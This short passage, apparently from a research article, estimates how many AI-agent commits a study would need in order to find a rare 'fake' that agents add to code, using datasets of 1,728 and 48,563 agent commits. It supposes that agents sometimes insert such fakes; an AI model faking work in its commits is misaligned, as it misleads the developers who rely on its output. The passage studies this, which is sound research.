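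Such a study would need many commits. If one agent commit in a thousand added a fake of this kind, the 1,728 agent-assisted commits that Ghimire and Damian examined would contain about two. The 48,563 agent commits that Hora and Robbes collected would contain about 49, enough for a rough estimate.
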